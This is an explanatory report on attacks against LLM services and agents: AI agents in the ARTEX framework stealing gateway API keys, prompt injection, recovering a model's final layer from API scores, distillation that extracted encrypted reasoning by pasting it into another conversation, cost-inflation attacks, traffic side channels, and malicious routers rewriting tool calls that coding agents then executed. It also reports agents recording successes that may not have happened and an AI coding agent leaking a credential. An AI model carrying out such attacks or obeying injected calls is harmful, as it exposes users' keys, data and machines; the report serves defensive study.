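### AI agents that sent Amazon their notes

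In a post on 13 November 2026, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described decoys that posed as model endpoints between 3 October and 5 November. Attackers were using ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out the steps of a test break-in. The agents need a model to decide what to do next, and some used Amazon's decoys as that model, which gave Amazon an unusual view of the attackers' side.

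Like the shop's assistant, an agent sends its background with every request, so Amazon received the agents' standing instructions, the history of the tools they had used and their findings so far. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes one campaign in those records that searched the open internet for LiteLLM, Dify, Open WebUI and similar programs, took the provider keys stored inside, tested them and added the working ones to a pool. The campaign then used the pool to pay for the models that ran the search for more keys.

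The agents graded a lead as level 1 and a key that worked in a call as level 2. Level 3 required a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance they could spend. Keys that had been public for more than 30 days counted as low-value, presumably because their owners had cancelled them or other thieves had used up their balances.

Most of the entry methods were old. The agents looked for unfinished installations that any visitor could claim, management pages without a login, secrets in web page code, and default passwords, including the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide. They also used known flaws in Langflow and RAGFlow, both of which had fixes, and a login bypass in One API and related gateways. By mid-November, nobody had named a version that fixed the bypass.

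Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that Amazon's evidence comes from decoys rather than a victim's own investigation. The records describe work against "hundreds of targets", but they are largely the agents' own notes, and an agent can record a success that did not happen. An agent is less likely to be wrong about a successful call with a stolen key than about a promising lead. Amazon has not published how many of the targets lost a working key.

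Other companies have also seen ARTEX in use. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names several groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that have used it to speed up their existing methods. McCarthy and Ramati's *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026) reports cases from Wiz's research, including one the researchers could follow from both sides because the attacker's logs had leaked. Wiz refers to Google's threat intelligence group as "internal partners", so findings from Wiz and Google should not count as fully independent confirmations. All these companies sell security products and gain when customers are worried. Still, Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with one another and have their own data, so it is hard to doubt that attackers use ARTEX, though how often it succeeds is much less certain.

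### Which step each defence stops

Installing patches and taking management pages off the public internet would have stopped attackers before they got in. LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later fixes both the command flaw and the flaw that made it accept any token. Keeping management pages on a private network would also have protected operators in the days before a fix existed. Patching does not protect against a default password, and it works only if the new version is safe, which was not the case when attackers poisoned a LiteLLM package.

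Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store, a separate service that releases a secret only to approved programs. In the LiteLLM break-in, this would have kept the provider keys out of the environment variables that the attackers read first. The protection would have been partial, because the gateway must still obtain each key to use it, and an intruder who controls the gateway may be able to request the key or read it from memory. The store can log those requests, and staff can replace a key there without editing every application. The gateway's database account should also have access only to the records it needs.

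Outbound filtering would have interfered with the next steps. The attackers' code tried several download tools in turn to send out the stolen keys and fetch the miner, but all of them needed a connection to a machine the attackers controlled. A gateway has to reach only its model providers, its database and a few other services. If the network blocks everything else, including unusual DNS lookups, which can carry small amounts of data, stolen secrets are much harder to send out. Outbound filtering still leaves a gap, because the attackers in the Kestra case stored some of what they stole in Kestra's own data store and could perhaps have collected it through the public interface they had used to enter.

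Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful. A key that expires after an hour is of little use to a reseller who sells monthly subscriptions, but the short lifetime does not stop a thief who uses the key within ten seconds. hrbrmstr notes that replacing keys every night can leave a thief with a working one for most of a day. If the thief controls the gateway, it may issue a new credential when the old one expires.

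Usage alerts can catch the testing stage, but an alert triggered only by high spending will miss a request for one token. Duggan repeats Google's advice to watch for bursts of these small requests and to treat the unexpected activation of an AI service as a critical event. The second alert would have helped the victims who had never used AI, since any activation in their accounts was suspicious. Canary credentials give an even clearer signal because no legitimate program uses them.

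Replacing a stolen key is necessary, but it can fail or cause new problems. One customer told AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that a replacement key had leaked too, because the application that exposed the first key was still exposing its secrets. JetStream, a security vendor, describes a company that disrupted its production systems by replacing all its model keys in an emergency. JetStream recommends giving users and agents virtual keys, which it also sells. The advice is sound when one application leaks its key, because staff can cancel that virtual key without replacing the provider's key. After a break-in at the gateway, they have to replace both kinds of key.

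### How a spending cap bounds the loss

Suppose the shop's support assistant normally uses $60 of model time a day, and the provider refuses requests on the support team's key after $200 of use in a calendar day. A thief copies the key at 18:00 on Friday, and staff discover the theft at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. At the rate of $100,000 a day that Google reported, a key without this limit would cost the shop $262,500.

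With the cap, the thief can use at most one allowance on each of the four calendar days, or $800 in total. That assumes the provider counts spending instantly. If the count runs ten minutes behind, the thief can spend about another $694 each day before the cap takes effect. The upper limit is then:

loss ≤ days × (daily cap + spending rate × delay) = 4 × ($200 + $694) ≈ $3,600

Most of that loss now comes from the delay, so lowering the cap to $100 would save only $400, while cutting the delay to one minute would save about $2,500. A monthly cap of $6,000 would allow the same average spending but let the thief spend all of it on the first evening. A budget alert without a cap would send a message on Friday night and let the spending continue until someone read it.

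The shop also needs a spending limit at the provider, because a limit on a virtual key applies only to requests that pass through the gateway. The LiteLLM attackers took the provider keys, so they could have called the providers directly and avoided the gateway's limits. The provider's limit should cover the whole billing account as well as each key, because the attacker in Sugue's account kept creating new service accounts to escape limits on the old ones.

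Once the thief has used up the day's $200 cap, the provider also refuses the shop's own requests, and customers get no answers until midnight. The shop could set a higher cap to allow for busy days, but a thief could then spend more. With separate keys for each team, the support assistant would stop, but the marketing team's application would keep running on its own allowance.

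## Laboratory attacks that use only requests the API accepts

A caller can do damage without stealing a key, using only requests that the API is designed to accept. Such requests can redirect an application's model, copy a commercial model's abilities or run up a large bill. Someone who sends no requests can also infer a conversation's topic from the encrypted replies. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, which can show that an attack works with a given kind of access but not how many people use it.

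### Instructions hidden in a returns policy

Prompt injection works because an application sends instructions and data to the model as one stretch of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. An attacker can type an instruction into the chat (direct injection) or plant one in a document that the application later retrieves (indirect injection). A malicious router between the application and the model could also insert one. In each case, the provider's API accepts the request because it is correctly formed and carries a valid key.

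Researchers demonstrated indirect injection against real applications in 2023. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed. A 2024 benchmark of ten defences found that none was robust, and two test suites showed that agents with tools remained vulnerable in realistic tasks. Those experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may resist more attempts. But as of September 2026, Kenney and colleagues knew of no published defence that fully prevents injection.

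That check doesn't stop an injected instruction to do something the customer is allowed to do, such as cancel their own order. Kenney and colleagues recommend a fixed policy check on every call, covering the destination, the operation, the amount of data and the user's entitlement. They would also require a person to approve transfers, deletions and other actions with serious consequences.

### A vault that makes the call

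Injected text can also target an agent's keys. If a developer puts a key in the standing instructions, or a user pastes one into the chat, the key may end up in conversation histories, logs and generated code, and an injected instruction could make the model repeat it. Kenney and colleagues tested a design that keeps the key out of the model's text. Their employer, Corvic AI, sells the design as Corvic Security Vault.

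In this design, the agent's code runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. The code can read a list of connectors, each of which pairs an outside service with a stored credential. It names a connector and sends its request without the credential. A component outside the sandbox adds the credential only if the request is going to that connector's address.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. All 16 probes gave the security result that the researchers had written down in advance. With the GitHub connector, the code made a successful authenticated request even though its own copy of the request contained no credential. Searches of 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations found no keys. "Echo" services, which send back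 whatever they receive, returned no key. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it had no credentials, so the vault had not sent the GitHub key there either.

The FRED connector did not work because its settings put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome. That is fair, but it weakens half of their evidence, because showing that a key isn't sent to the wrong place means little unless it is also sent to the right one. Only the GitHub experiment showed both.

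The larger gap is that the researchers did not attempt a prompt injection. They also did not test redirects, the renewal of expired tokens or an attacker-controlled destination. Instead, they scored eight threats out of 25, using their own judgement of likelihood and impact. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for injection fell only to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15. These scores make sense because the vault prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If the GitHub key can delete a repository, injected text might still lead the agent to request the deletion, and the vault would authenticate the request. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next experiment would be to run an established injection benchmark against a vault.

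### What output scores reveal about a model

Injection targets the application, but a caller can also use valid requests to learn about the model itself. Before a language model produces each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The last step starts from a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix **W** to get *l* scores, one per token:

scores = **W** × hidden state

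The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the vocabulary size *l* is 32,000 and the hidden state size *h* is 4,096. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of **W**. If the hidden state had two numbers and the vocabulary had three tokens, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane.

A caller can find the hidden dimension, *h*, by collecting score lists for many different prompts and computing their rank, which is the number of independent directions they span. Each new list raises the rank by one until it reaches *h*, and after that every new list is a combination of earlier ones.

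Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on open models whose dimensions they already knew. For Pythia 1.4B, they measured a rank of 2,048, the correct value. Computers round their numbers, so later lists are never perfect combinations of earlier ones. The researchers therefore looked for a sharp drop in the size of the directions instead of a point where the rank stopped growing exactly. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757, they measured 757.

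Commercial APIs did not return complete score lists. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities, a form of the scores, for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let callers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Both features had legitimate uses. By combining them, a caller could bring any token into the top five and recover the full list over many requests.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the hidden dimension of its ada model (1,024) for about $1 and its babbage model (2,048) for about $2. They recovered the matrix **W** for both models, up to an unknown linear transformation, for $4 and $12. Measuring the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish them. The attack reached only the final layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to other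 layers.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, using measures like those the paper proposes. One proposal was to refuse any request that both adjusts scores and asks for log probabilities, since the attack was ten times cheaper when a request could do both. Others were to replace score adjustment with a list of forbidden tokens, add noise to the scores, or limit how many adjusted requests a caller can make for one prompt. All of these make the API less useful to honest developers, some of whom use score adjustment to control the form of a model's output.

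### Copying the answers through thousands of accounts

Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing a layer was more dangerous than distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and needs no special API features. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distill those models without permission, and the evidence for this comes from the laboratories' accounts of their own traffic rather than from experiments.

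Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google has described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

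Rate limits on individual accounts can do little against this. In the campaigns Anthropic reported, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each over the entire campaign, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign against OpenAI in which the company observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. Defenders therefore have to compare accounts with one another. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts that all target one narrow ability.

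The July campaign sought what OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task. OpenAI gave callers this record only in encrypted form. Without breaking the encryption, the attackers copied the encrypted text into another conversation and got the model to write it out in readable form. This worked because there was no check that the encrypted text belonged to the conversation in which it appeared. OpenAI has since fixed this.

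*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced in November. If a caller edits an earlier message, the API now drops the protected reasoning that followed it. A classifier also checks the text that the model sends to tools for reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These results cover only the attacks that OpenAI tried, and the changes do not affect distillation from ordinary answers, which the API has to provide.

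O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong. The objection has some merit for the shop, whose staff would want to know why the assistant tried to cancel an order. A log of every tool call would show what the assistant did, but not why.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. A company can measure only the distillers it detects, so some of the drop could come from distillers getting better at hiding.

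The evidence for who was responsible varies. Anthropic cites IP addresses, account metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from industry partners. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence, and told Johnson that it was withholding details for security reasons. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. All the accusers are commercial or political rivals of the accused, and Anthropic's February post uses its findings to argue for chip export controls. There is still good evidence of large-scale copying through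 fraudulent accounts, but it is much less certain how much this copying contributed to any particular rival model.

The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. A legitimate customer whose traffic looks suspicious would then receive worse answers without knowing it. If the provider blocked the account instead, the customer would notice and could appeal.

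### Why one request can cost as much as a hundred

A rate limit that counts only requests also fails against a caller who makes each request use a lot of computation. Early experiments used prompts that made a model write abnormally long outputs. Later ones hid hard decoy problems in retrieved documents so that the model used more tokens on reasoning, as *Clawdrain* (2026) recounts. Agents are more exposed because one message can set off a long series of tool calls.

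*OverServe* (2026) tests a tool and a prompt designed to work together. The tool truthfully reports the status of a background process. When nothing was changing, an agent running the Qwen model finished after 5 tool calls, one of them a status check. When updates kept arriving, it made 40 calls, 36 of them status checks, and stopped only because it reached its limit of 40 turns. The eightfold increase in calls would probably have been larger with a higher limit.

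To see why this matters for limits, suppose the shop allows each customer 20 messages a minute. For each new message, the assistant sends the hosted model 2,000 tokens of instructions, question and policy text. Each tool call adds 500 tokens for the call and its result. The assistant sends the whole text again every time it calls the model, so a message that leads to *k* tool calls, one after another, uses this many input tokens:

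tokens = 2,000 × (*k* + 1) + 500 × *k*(*k* + 1) / 2

An ordinary question about an order needs one tool call and 4,500 tokens. A message that causes 40 tool calls uses 492,000 tokens, 109 times as many, but the request limit still counts it as one message. The bill would grow by a smaller factor with many providers because they charge less for repeated text.

| Customer's message | Messages | Input tokens | Tool calls |
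|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order question | 1 | 4,500 | 1 |
| Question with a very long pasted document | 1 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Order check that keeps repeating | 1 | 492,000 | 40 |
| List of 50 parcels to track | 1 | 7,000 | 50 |

A limit of 30,000 tokens on each model call would stop the pasted document but not the repeating check, whose largest single call has 22,000 tokens. The same limit on the whole task would stop the repeating check after seven tool calls, but it would still allow the list of parcels, because the model can request all 50 lookups in one reply and each adds only 60 tokens. If the courier charges five cents a lookup, that message costs the shop $2.50 before any model fees. A separate limit of ten tool calls per message would stop that message. The shop still needs its limit on messages, since a script could send thousands of cheap ones.

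The largest cost increases in the literature required more access than a customer has. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task, but they controlled the tool server that the agent called. In *SkillBloat* (2026), the attacker supplies a "skill", a set of instructions that a coding agent loads. The cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41, nearly 26 times the original, but the average best increase in tokens was between 5 and 10 times, depending on the agent and model. A shop that uses only its own tools and instructions is exposed to these attacks only if someone compromises its tool server or alters its instructions.

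*SkillBloat* also tested a cap on output, which reduced the extra cost but sometimes prevented the agent from finishing its task. Limits therefore need to reflect how much legitimate tasks use, and an assistant that reaches its limit could pass the customer to a staff member. Repeated status checks are easier to handle because ordinary code outside the model can make the agent wait longer before each identical call. This slows the loop without cutting off a customer who has asked a long but reasonable question.

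### What encrypted replies reveal

Many applications stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words but adds only a constant amount to the size of each message. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can see the size and arrival time of each piece of the reply.

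McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this is enough to identify a topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They tested the classifiers on versions of the question held back from training.

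The main measure combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags). The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, usually from packet sizes alone. Scores for Amazon's Nova models were among the lowest, at 71% to 78%.

A real eavesdropper would face a harder task, because few conversations are about money laundering. The researchers projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic:

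precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision at 20% recall, which means finding a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This result is fragile. For three OpenAI models, projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce exactly that fall. A test of that size cannot show that a classifier would raise no false alarms among 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. They tested only one topic and single questions, though they expect longer conversations to reveal more.

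McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on a version of GPT-4o mini, a model whose traffic remained unusually easy to classify. Adding random text to each piece of the reply lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and grouping five tokens together lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The test data contained almost as many target conversations as unrelated ones. When the target is rarer, even a small drop in accuracy produces far more false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably makes current versions of the attack impractical.

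The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. All the published measurements predate these fixes, so they do not describe the services customers use now. Padding also leaves packet timing visible. *NetEcho* (2025), which examines seven common deployment set-ups and defences, describes how an observer can estimate the number of tokens in a packet even when the provider groups several together.

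A provider's padding protects only the connection between the provider and the shop. If the shop's assistant removes the padding and streams the reply to the customer's browser, someone on the customer's Wi-Fi can see the original pattern of sizes. To prevent this, the shop would have to add its own padding or send each reply in one piece. The second option hides the pattern but not the total length, and the customer has to wait for the whole answer.

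## Measurements and experiments on routers between application and model

The online shop runs its own gateway, but it could instead use a router, a third-party service that forwards requests to model providers. One account with a router gives access to many providers' models, sometimes at a lower price or in places where a provider restricts direct access, but the router's operator handles every prompt and reply.

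### Two encrypted connections

To use a router, the shop replaces the provider's address in its settings with the router's. TLS then protects the shop's connection only as far as the router. The router decrypts the request, picks an account with a provider, attaches that account's key and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The reply returns the same way, so the router can read the whole exchange. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this includes the prompts, the tool descriptions and results, any credentials in the text, and the tool calls that the model sends back.

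Tool calls are the most dangerous part of a model's response to alter because the application acts on them. If a router changed the order number in a lookup, the shop's code would receive a correctly formed request for the wrong order, with no sign of the change. The lookup tool's ownership check would still block it. But a coding agent runs commands on a programmer's computer, where an altered command runs with the programmer's full permissions.

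Routers also buy from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about the first systematic study of malicious routers, describes a chain that runs from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao to the aggregator that supplies it, then to the commercial router OpenRouter, and finally to the company that runs the model. Each of them can read and change everything that passes through it. The customer chose only the reseller, so its bill of materials could name the reseller but none of the companies behind it.

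### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account on each, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox and executed every tool call the router returned. They also planted bait, including AWS credentials and the key to an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50.

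| What happened | Paid routers, of 28 | Free routers, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| The router changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| The router did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used an Amazon credential that had passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

A later paper, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that 18 routers abused credentials. This figure is apparently the sum of the 17 Amazon cases and the one wallet case, which Liu and colleagues report separately. The two routers that acted only under certain conditions are among the nine that injected code.

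One of those two routers did nothing malicious during its first 50 requests, so a customer who tested it with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other acted maliciously only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. The researchers could also send only a limited number of requests, so nine is the minimum number of malicious routers in this sample.

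The nine routers are 2.1% of the sample, a rate that can't be generalized to all routers because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates dominated the free routers, and the study left out routers that companies run for themselves or open by invitation. One case among the 28 paid routers is also too few to tell whether paid routers are safer than free ones. The credential counts show that someone on the path read the bait, but in a chain of routers that person may not work for the router the researchers signed up with.

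Two further experiments showed how such chains carry traffic to strangers. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use, and other people ran 100 million tokens through it. The researchers also set up poorly protected relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses, and unknown operators built these into working routes. The relays handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already set to run commands without approval, so a malicious relay would not have needed to hide what it was doing.

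### From an altered reply to an executed command

Liu and colleagues also built their own router and sent altered tool calls to four agent programs. The programs accepted the format of nearly all the calls, but the researchers did not measure whether the agents carried them out. In July 2026, Fu and colleagues measured whether agents carried out such calls.

They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. They took three real bug-fixing tasks, recorded an ordinary run of each, and replayed it with one reply altered, so any difference came from the alteration. This gave 1,200 runs for each setting. The altered replies came in four levels of subtlety:

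- At level 1, the router replaced the whole reply with the malicious call.
- At level 2, it kept the reply and added the call at the end.
- At level 3, it also rewrote the explanation so that the call seemed to belong to the task.
- At level 4, it generated a new reply by blending the model's word choices with and without the malicious instruction, which left no seam for a reviewer to find.

None of the four agents tested (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any injected call at any level. This measure covers only whether an agent refused a call, so some commands may not have achieved their purpose. In one run, an agent was investigating a false alarm in a code checker when the injected call made it download and run a script from the internet. The agent then continued with the task.

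Stricter permission modes made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, and the router's call arrived after the model had finished. Some modes have a second model review risky calls, but those review requests also passed through the router, which could tamper with them. Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one at a time, so their result does not show that human approval fails. A person would probably catch a strange download more easily than a well-explained one.

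A programmer who checked only the finished work might notice little. With level 1 injections, the share of tasks that Claude Code completed fell by 0.91 percentage points with each of two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus.

The researchers then tested two defences on Claude Code. The first was an allowlist, which lets a command through only if every web domain and software package in it is on an approved list. The second was a reviewer model that the agent contacted directly, bypassing the router. They tried four models in this role.

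| Level of injection | Blocked by the allowlist | Blocked by the reviewer, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replaced reply | 34.9% | 49.9% to 64.4% |
| 2. Added call | 44.1% | 40.3% to 51.1% |
| 3. Rewritten explanation | 31.1% | 41.5% to 51.8% |
| 4. Blended reply | 30.8% | 39.1% to 50.8% |

Both also stopped legitimate work. Between 30% and 44% of the calls the allowlist blocked were harmless. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best reviewer on this measure, the share was between 9% and 14%, while Kimi-2.7 Code blocked more harmless calls than malicious ones at levels 3 and 4. In the level 1 results broken down by tool, no reviewer examined an edit to an existing file, although 49 of the 400 samples were edits.

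Liu and colleagues had reported a far better result for a similar allowlist, which blocked all 1,000 of their malicious samples and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless commands. Most of the gap arises because all their samples fetched something from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package, which an allowlist checks for. Many of Fu and colleagues' samples did neither, since a router can plant a bug in a file without downloading anything. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they placed the harmful file on an approved domain and their allowlist blocked nothing.

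None of these defences can compare the reply that arrives with the original. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign each reply, including the model's name, the tool call and a random number chosen by the customer. The customer's software would check the signature before acting on the reply. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered this. Signatures would also not protect secrets in the prompt, because the router reads the prompt before the provider receives it.

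### Prompts stolen where the models run

Even an honest router has to pass prompts to a host. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. As bait, each prompt contained a web link and credentials that appeared nowhere else. If anyone opened the link or tried the credentials, Dragos knew which prompt had leaked.

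The bait revealed break-ins at three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest. Dragos had sent that host a couple of hundred Amazon keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The thief took every request from those periods, including some that the host had rejected before a model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. Customers' prompts came in by the same route, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thief copied those too.

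Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that the host does not store the prompt. An intruder can still copy the prompt when it arrives.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and kept what customers sent. One seller in France manually tried to log in with passwords from two prompts. A key this seller tested had reached the marketplace through a different router, which had been forwarding some traffic there without telling its customers.

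Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory's systems had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked as zero retention or no data collection, the share was about two-thirds. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest, MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and visited a portion of those links. MiniMax has switched this off for the routes it identified, and found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties apart from the link visits.

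Decoy prompts are good evidence of a leak because the secret they contain has only one source. They do not detect a thief who reads a prompt without using the decoy credential, so there were probably more than three break-ins. They also cannot show what share of customers' prompts leaked. Dragos sells security services, but one of the hosts has partly confirmed the findings. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent at Together AI published a credential by mistake. An intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July, and the samples contained five of the researchers' decoy credentials. Together AI had collected the samples for testing, which shows that a host may keep prompts for reasons its customers never considered.

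On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list and notified potentially affected customers. Some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary, so the number is not a count of proven violations. The findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run its own checks, tracing where providers forward requests, and asking for evidence before it restores an endpoint to the list. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Dragos did not name the three breached hosts either, and the matching numbers do not establish that the hosts and the removed providers are the same companies.

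Customers therefore cannot tell whether a host they used was involved unless someone contacts them. People furthest down the chain are worst placed to find out, because they may never have heard of the host. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a separate incident in which a break-in at the model host Fireworks AI exposed conversations from the assistant in Notion, a note-taking application.

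### Which model answered

A router or host can also save money on every request by serving a cheaper model than the one it names. A host might instead compress the named model by storing its weights less precisely, which it may not regard as a substitution, or change the model's behaviour with hidden instructions. Dragos found one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. For the shop's assistant, that would lengthen the first call to the model from 2,000 tokens to about 3,000.

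An auditor can test for substitution by comparing answers. Suppose the shop has an ambiguous customer message that the genuine model labels "delivery" 60% of the time and a cheaper model labels "delivery" 50% of the time. The shop sends the message many times to the suspect endpoint and to a copy of the model that it trusts. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the substitute, it needs roughly this many answers from each:

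answers = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* is the genuine model's rate and *q* is the endpoint's. The number rises steeply if the endpoint uses the substitute for only some requests, because the average difference shrinks.

| Requests answered by the cheaper model | Endpoint's "delivery" rate | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 385 |
| Half | 55% | 1,530 |
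| One in ten | 59% | 37,800 |

A practical test would get more information per request by combining many prompts and comparing whole answers, but mixing the substitute's answers with the genuine model's would weaken it in the same way. The test also needs a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the shop can run the published weights. For a commercial model, it has to buy answers directly from the provider, and a model update that has reached only one of the two endpoints could look like fraud. A dishonest endpoint could also detect the test and answer it with the genuine model, much as one of the routers studied by Liu and colleagues behaved well for its first 50 requests.

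If an API reports how likely the model was to choose each token, a single request shows the difference between 60% and 50% that would otherwise take hundreds of answers to establish. The auditor has to allow for small differences because chips and software round numbers differently, and a lightly compressed model may fall within that allowance. Many endpoints do not report probabilities. Carlini and colleagues proposed adding noise to them as a defence against model theft, but the noise would also make this test less precise. The larger problem is that the suspect endpoint supplies the probabilities, so its operator could make them up or copy them from the genuine model.

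Hardware attestation avoids judging a model by its output. A host can run its inference server in protected hardware that signs a statement of the software it loaded. If the statement also covers the weights, customers get something like the hash that a bill of materials otherwise lacks for a hosted model. This requires the host's cooperation and limits customers to the models such hosts offer. Attesting only the router is easier because the provider does not have to change anything, but it cannot prove which model the provider ran.

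### How an enclave proves what it is running

Xie and colleagues built such a router, AEGIS, in June 2026. The part that handles readable text runs in an Amazon Nitro Enclave, an isolated area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or change. The host, which is the operator's ordinary machine, handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account.

Attestation depends on a measurement, which is a hash of the exact software that the enclave loaded. The customer's software checks it as follows:

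1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and build instructions, signs the expected measurement and enters it in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
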